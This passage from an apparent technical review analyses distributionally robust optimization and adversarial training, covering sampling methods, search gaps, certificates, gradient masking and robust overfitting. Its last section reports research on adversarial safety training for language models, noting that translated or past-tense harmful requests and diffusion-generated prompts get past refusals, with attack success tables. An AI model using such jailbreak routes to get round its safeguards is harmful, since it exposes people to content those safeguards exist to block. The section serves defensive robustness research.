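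### Gradient ascent with noise

Sampling blindly around each data point ignores the gradient. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead adds noise to the penalised gradient ascent. With a penalty of $\lambda\|z'-z\|^2$, the update is

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \eta\big(\nabla \ell(z_k) - 2\lambda(z_k - z)\big) + \sqrt{2\eta\tau}\, \xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. This procedure, known as Langevin dynamics, draws approximate samples from the worst-case density after many small steps. With $\tau = 0$, it is the ascent of Sinha and colleagues.

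The noise lets a point leave a poor local maximum, so convergence to the right distribution doesn't require a penalty strong enough to make the objective concave. Convergence can be extremely slow, though, because at low temperature the noise rarely moves a point from one peak to another. Wang proves convergence for any bounded loss with a Lipschitz gradient, but the guarantee applies only after at least $4e^{8B/\tau}$ steps, where $B$ bounds the range of the loss. For $B = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, that is more than $10^{35}$ steps, so the guarantee can be useless in practice when the penalty is weak.

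One version of the method runs the sampler to high accuracy before every model update, and the other takes only one noisy step per update. According to the introduction, the second version has a faster rate, but the theorem gives both the same dependence on accuracy, about $1/\delta^6$ gradient evaluations. The theorem for the second version also assumes infinitely many samples for each data point.

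Wang trained small convolutional networks with the one-step version and attacked them with projected gradient steps. On MNIST, the networks made fewer errors than those trained with Wasserstein DRO at every attack size. On CIFAR-10, an entropy weight of $\kappa = 0.01$ also helped, but $\kappa = 1$ reduced accuracy on unperturbed images to 10%, no better than guessing.

### Why high dimension makes smoothing expensive

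Smoothing generally lowers the worst-case value at the same budget. When the reference is a probability distribution, the entropy term in the Sinkhorn distance is never negative, so the Sinkhorn ball lies inside the Wasserstein ball with the same limit on transport cost.

Smoothing can greatly reduce the worst-case increase in loss when the radius is small. For a linear loss with slope $g$ in one dimension and a uniform reference distribution, the smoothed increase is close to $\varepsilon g$ if the temperature $\tau$ is far below $\varepsilon g$, but only about $(\varepsilon g)^2/(6\tau)$ if it is far above. With $g = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the smoothed increase is about 60 times smaller than the unsmoothed one. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the temperature must shrink faster than the radius for the first-order effect to match that of the pointwise adversarial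 risk.

In high dimension, the noise also moves points away from the best destination. If the penalised objective is quadratic around its maximum, its value at a sample from the entropic worst case is on average $m\tau/2$ below the maximum in $m$ dimensions, whatever the curvature. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, keeping this shortfall below 0.1 requires a temperature below 0.000065. The noise can also be much larger than the usual attack radius of 0.5. Under Wang's transport cost, where the loss is flat, $\kappa = 0.01$ gives each pixel value a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise a typical Euclidean length of 5.5.

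A low temperature reduces both effects but makes sampling harder. Suppose the region of high loss is half as wide as the allowed range in every coordinate. In eight dimensions, it fills 1/256 of the allowed cube, so about 2,000 of Piat and colleagues' 500,000 samples would land in it. In 3,072 dimensions, it fills about $10^{-925}$ of the cube, and uniform sampling would never find it. Langevin dynamics can follow the gradient towards such a region, but at low temperature it behaves much like gradient ascent and can stay near the same local maxima for a very long time.

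## What the approximation does to the trained model

A training run perturbs a batch of data, updates the model, and perturbs the next batch against the updated model. A poor perturbation understates the current worst-case loss and can also push the next update in the wrong direction.

### The gradient at the perturbed points

Let $F(\theta)$ be the penalised risk of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $T_\theta(z)$ be the best destination of a data point $z$ for that model. If the best destination is unique and the loss is smooth, Danskin's theorem gives

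$$\nabla F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, T_\theta(Z))\big].$$

We can therefore perturb the data, hold the perturbed points fixed and differentiate the loss as in ordinary training. Changing $\theta$ also moves the best destination, but the penalised objective has zero slope there, so a small movement does not change its value to first order. The same formula holds for the pointwise adversarial risk, because the allowed region around each data point does not depend on $\theta$. If several destinations tie for best, $F$ can have a kink, as it does at $\theta = 0$ in the example with two peaks of heights $1 + \theta$ and $1 - \theta$.

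Stopping an attack early affects the gradient more than the risk. For the loss $\theta z^2/2$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, the parameter gradient at a perturbed point $z'$ is $z'^2/2$, which equals $2z^2$ at the best destination, $2z$. Three ascent steps of size 0.5 reach $1.875z$, where the gradient is $1.758z^2$. This is 12% too small, although the search gap is only 0.8% of the penalised risk. The gradient error is roughly proportional to the distance from the best destination, while the search gap is proportional to the square of that distance.

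When the attack is unfinished, the training update is the gradient of neither the target risk nor the attained penalised value. After one attack step, the perturbed point is $(1 + \theta/2)z$, which depends on $\theta$. Differentiating the attained penalised value through this dependence gives $1.375z^2$ at $\theta = 1$, while training with the perturbed point held fixed uses $1.125z^2$.

### Training with an inexact adversary

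Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues adapt a standard result on min-max problems to show how search gaps accumulate. Suppose the loss is convex in $\theta$ and its parameter gradient never exceeds $C$ in length. Training takes $H$ projected gradient steps of a suitable fixed size, and at step $t$ it uses a map $T_t$ with search gap $s_t$. If $D$ is the distance from the initial parameters to the best ones $\theta^*$, the average $\bar\theta$ of the parameters along the run satisfies

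$$F(\bar\theta) - F(\theta^*) \le \frac{CD}{\sqrt H} + \frac1H \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} s_t.$$

The proof compares the current model with the best one on the same perturbed data. By convexity, the current model's average loss exceeds the best model's by at most the inner product of the update direction with $\theta_t - \theta^*$. On these data, the best model's penalised value is at most $F(\theta^*)$, and the current model's is $F(\theta_t) - s_t$. So $F(\theta_t) - F(\theta^*)$ is at most the inner product plus $s_t$. The average of the inner products over the run is at most $CD/\sqrt H$.

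Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term of the bound, but longer training reduces the second only if the attack improves. The bound holds for any penalty, including those too weak for gradient ascent to find the global maximum. It can be pessimistic. If the loss is the sum of a function of $\theta$ and a function of $z$, the parameter gradient does not depend on how the data are perturbed, so even a large search gap does not affect the parameter updates.

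A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the comparison with the best model breaks down. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold near local minimisers, but they don't prove it. Sinha and colleagues do have a theorem for losses that are not convex in $\theta$. It bounds the average squared length of $\nabla F$ during training by a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt H$ plus

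$$\frac{2 L_{\theta z}^2\, s}{2\lambda - L},$$

where $s$ is the search gap at each data point, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient, and $L_{\theta z}$ measures how fast the parameter gradient changes as the input moves. The fraction follows from strong concavity, which places a point with search gap $s$ within $\sqrt{2s/(2\lambda - L)}$ of the best destination.

This theorem requires $\lambda > L/2$ and guarantees only a nearly stationary point, which may still be a poor model. In their MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues chose a penalty that made the objective strongly concave at 98% of the training points. They acknowledge that with a small penalty their method becomes a heuristic like the others, and it did worse than the alternatives against large perturbations. Neither theorem applies to a large network trained with a weak penalty.

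### Bounds from below and from above

Any map that moves the data by an average squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ gives a lower bound on the trained model's DRO risk, because the resulting distribution lies in the $W_2$ ball. Attacks can therefore prove that a model is fragile, but not that it is robust.

By duality, the DRO risk is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^2$ plus the penalised risk for every $\lambda > 0$. This bound can fail if we replace the maximum at each data point with the value that gradient ascent finds. For example, suppose the loss is $3z + \sin(10z)$, with a data point at 0, and the radius $\varepsilon$ is about 1.42, the distance to the best destination for $\lambda = 1$. With the true maximum, the formula gives 5.25, which is exactly the DRO risk. Small gradient steps stop at the first ripple in the loss, and using the value there gives about 3.5, so the true risk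 is 50% higher than the supposed upper bound.

An upper bound on the inner maximum is enough to guarantee a limit on the worst-case risk. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L_0$, one such bound is the ordinary risk plus $L_0\varepsilon$. With the known bound of about $10^6$ for AlexNet and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the second term is 500,000, far above the cross-entropy of 6.9 that results from guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes.

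The certificate of Sinha and colleagues also covers the step from the training set to new data. Let $P_0$ be the distribution from which the $n$ training points came. With high probability, and for all models, radii and penalties at once,

$$\sup_{Q:\; W_2(Q, P_0) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)] \le \lambda\varepsilon^2 + \mathbb{E}_{P_n}\Big[\max_{z'}\big\{\ell(\theta, z') - \lambda\, d(z', Z)^2\big\}\Big] + e_n.$$

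The theorem assumes a bounded loss, and $e_n$ covers the sampling error. Without $e_n$, the right side is exact at one radius, the distance that the optimal perturbation moves the training data. For the quadratic loss with training points 1 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the penalised risk and the squared distance are both 5. At $\varepsilon^2 = 5$, the right side is therefore 10, which equals the average loss on the perturbed data. At $\varepsilon^2 = 1$, it is 6, but the DRO risk of the training data is 5.24.

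For large networks the certificate is weak for two reasons. First, computing the maximum reliably requires a penalty above $L/2$, which certifies only small perturbations. Second, the sampling error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ training examples. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 15 before including any constants.

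Sinha and colleagues concede that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave $e_n$ out of their plots. Without $e_n$, the certificate was close to the estimated worst-case test loss near the radius reached in training, both for MNIST and for a network with two hidden layers of four and two units. They also suggest applying duality directly to a test set. This removes $e_n$, but the result covers only shifts of those test examples, and the inner maximum is no easier to compute.

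### Gradient masking

Training can reduce the attained risk by making the attack less effective. In the example with two peaks, suppose the attack always climbs the peak of height $1 - \theta$. Starting at $\theta = 0.5$, training raises $\theta$ because this lowers the loss at the points the attack finds. By $\theta = 1$, the attained loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0, while the true worst-case loss has risen from 1.5 to 2.

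The loss in this example is linear in $\theta$ at every input, so the theorem on inexact adversaries applies. The failure is consistent with the theorem because the search gap grows from 1 to 2 during the run. The training loss improves steadily, so watching it alone would not reveal the failure.

Gradient masking occurs when a neural network learns a loss surface whose gradients near the data are of little use to an attacker, for example because they are nearly zero or change direction over short distances. The harmful inputs still exist, and a search that does not rely on those gradients may find them.

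A common check for gradient masking is to compare a model's accuracy under projected gradient descent with its accuracy under AutoAttack. A large difference reveals masking, but a small one shows only that the attacks in AutoAttack found few adversarial examples that projected gradient descent had missed. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that the small difference for their input-convex map on CIFAR-10 certifies genuine robustness, which seems too strong to us.

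### When a lower worst-case loss means lower accuracy

Solving the DRO problem exactly with cross-entropy loss can still select the less accurate of two classifiers. Suppose there are three classes, all the data belong to the first, and neither classifier's output depends on the input. One assigns probability 0.34 to the correct class and 0.33 to each of the others, so it is always right and has a cross-entropy of 1.08. The other assigns 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to one wrong class, so it is always wrong but has a cross-entropy of 0.71. Moving an input doesn't change either classifier's output, so these are also the DRO risks at every radius and for every $p$.

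Le and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for nearly every loss. DRO risk under a loss ranks all classifiers by robust accuracy on every finite data set and at every positive radius only if the loss is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label. Such a loss is the same for confident and hesitant correct predictions, so its gradient is useless for training.

A second theorem covers cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the score-difference losses that many attacks use. At every positive radius, there is a data set on which a classifier with a robust error rate as close to 100% as we like has a lower DRO risk than a classifier with no robust errors. The theorem allows any measurable classifiers, including ones that no training run would produce, so it doesn't show how often this ranking occurs in practice.

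Le and colleagues also looked for reversals among trained networks. They compared a ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 models, maximising classification error and cross-entropy separately over the same candidate perturbations. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 for $p = 1$, 2 and $\infty$. The attacks give only lower bounds on the DRO risks, so the true risks might have a different order. They also found a reversal for each of the eight pairs by choosing a single image that one model misclassified with a lower loss than the other model had when classifying the image correctly.

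A low enough cross-entropy guarantees accuracy. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, or 0.693, so the DRO error rate is at most the DRO cross-entropy divided by 0.693. For example, a DRO cross-entropy of 0.1 limits the error rate to 14.4%. When the cross-entropy is above 0.693, the bound exceeds 100% and does not limit the error rate. Robust image classifiers with accuracies around 50% under attack are in this range, so reducing a search gap in cross-entropy need not improve their accuracy.

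### An early attempt to train with a shared budget

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, tried to improve existing training methods by limiting the average perturbation across images instead of the perturbation of each image. They start with a transport cost that equals the distance up to $\varepsilon$ and is infinite beyond it. Every transport plan with a finite cost then satisfies an average budget of $\varepsilon$, so the optimal multiplier on the budget constraint is zero and the DRO problem reduces to standard adversarial training.

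During training, the cost beyond $\varepsilon$ is steep but finite. The attack takes gradient-sign steps followed by a penalty step back towards the original image, with no projection. After each batch, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the average cost of the perturbations exceeds $\varepsilon$ and falls if it doesn't.

They applied this change to standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Standard adversarial training here also includes the loss on the original images. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions on original and perturbed images, and MART gives this penalty more weight where the model is less confident in the correct class. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, first with the original method and then with the modified one.

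| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.9 → 90.0% | 42.5 → 44.8% | 39.3 → 41.9% |
| TRADES | 90.9 → 92.2% | 49.1 → 49.9% | 46.7 → 47.8% |
| MART | 90.6 → 92.3% | 48.2 → 49.1% | 44.8 → 48.5% |

The improvement is consistent, and for a larger network tested on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images it was between 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. It probably has little to do with sharing a budget across images. The worst case for a shared budget would move some images much further than others, but the steep cost prevents this. By the end of training with the modified standard method, 77.9% of pixel changes were larger than $\varepsilon$, and none was larger than $1.1\varepsilon$. The model had therefore trained on perturbations about a tenth larger than those of the original method. Bui and colleagues argue that the flexibility to exceed $\varepsilon$ lets perturbations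 reach better local maxima, but they don't include the obvious control, standard training at $1.1\varepsilon$.

Gradient masking may explain the most striking results in the paper. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.4 per pixel, the modified TRADES model kept 94.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 0.6% for the original. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so a network that compares each pixel with 0.5 could really be this robust. But that comparison also produces gradients close to zero, which would defeat this attack whether or not the model was robust. Bui and colleagues report no AutoAttack results at that limit.

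### Robust overfitting

The splitting, budget and search gaps all concern one data distribution. Performance also differs between the training set and new data, and even a perfect worst-case search on the training set would not remove this gap. In adversarial training, the gap often widens late in the run, as accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images but starts to fall on test images, usually soon after the learning rate is first reduced. Rice and colleagues described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020.

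In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Bui and colleagues' method overfits in the same way. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255, using three random seeds and, for the ResNet-18, 200 epochs. Their own method adds a second budget, for sampling error. After perturbing a batch, it gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses, while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal weights and the new ones to at most 0.1. In a batch of two examples, the weights could shift from 0.5 each to 0.71 and 0.29.

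The table shows test accuracy under a ten-step attack, at the best epoch and at the end of training.

| Method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, final | Wide ResNet, best | Wide ResNet, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.91% | 45.16% | 55.64% | 48.81% |
| Bui and colleagues | 53.23% | 46.60% | 55.82% | 49.01% |
| Liu and colleagues | 51.95% | 48.58% | 53.87% | 51.26% |

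At the best epoch, the method of Bui and colleagues beats standard training by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. Both methods lose about 7 points to overfitting. The extra budget cuts that loss by at least half, but stopping at the right time is more effective, as standard training at its best epoch beats both the best and the final results of Liu and colleagues. They chose the best epoch by test accuracy, which slightly inflates these figures, but a separate validation set could be used instead.

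Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the pointwise adversarial risk on new data is at most their training objective at a somewhat larger radius. The guarantee is vacuous for CIFAR-10 at the settings they use. When the training radius exceeds the test radius by 8/255, the bound on the failure probability is below 1 only if about 900 balls of radius 0.016 per pixel cover all possible images. Two images that differ by more than 0.032 in any pixel need separate balls, so the 50,000 training images alone would require far more. They argue that images have a low intrinsic dimension, around 26 for CIFAR-10, but this doesn't reduce the number of balls enough.

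Even with unlimited data and computation, a robust model can lose ordinary accuracy. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off between ordinary and DRO risk in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. By the earlier formula for linear regression with a $W_2$ ball, the DRO risk rises with the size of the coefficients as well as the residuals, so the best robust model has smaller coefficients than the ordinary optimum. Suppose $y = x + \text{noise}$, where $x$ and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The ordinary optimum $\beta = 1$ has an ordinary risk of 1 and a DRO risk of 2.25. The robust optimum $\beta = 0.42$ has risks of 1.33 and 1.87. Mehrabi and colleagues also show that there is no trade-off for linear classifiers on a mixture of two Gaussian distributions with Euclidean perturbations, because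 one model minimises both risks.

### Missing prompts in language model training

Adversarial safety training for language models takes harmful requests, perturbs their internal numerical representations (embeddings) to make the model comply, and trains it to refuse. Models trained this way can resist elaborate attacks but still comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute these failures to the small, fixed set of training prompts, which they distinguish from errors caused by an imperfect search around each prompt.

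Their method generates new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a response to prompts that might have produced it. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and ran ordinary adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts. They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours. The table shows the share of these behaviours on which each attack succeeded.

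| Training | Gradient-based suffix search | Random prompt variations | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings, fixed prompts | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| New prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| New prompts and perturbed embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The "any attack" column includes two further attacks. Neither perturbing embeddings nor adding new prompts was enough by itself. Perturbing embeddings protected the model near its training prompts, while new prompts protected it against requests that the original set had missed. The kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour stopped 46% of the diffusion-generated attacks, while training on sixteen ineffective ones stopped 39%.

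The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because the strongest test attack generates prompts the same way the training procedure does. Training and testing used different collections of harmful behaviours, so success against this attack shows that the model generalises to new behaviours, but it is weaker evidence of robustness to translation or other kinds of rewording. Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts approximates the risk over natural prompts if the diffusion model is accurate enough, but they assume that accuracy and don't measure it.

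Their inner search has no radius, and only the number of gradient steps limits the perturbation. The DRO risk for an unlimited radius is not a useful target here, because an unlimited radius would let an attacker replace a prompt's embeddings with anything. The attained risk depends on where the search starts and when it stops, and a stronger search would change what the model trains against.
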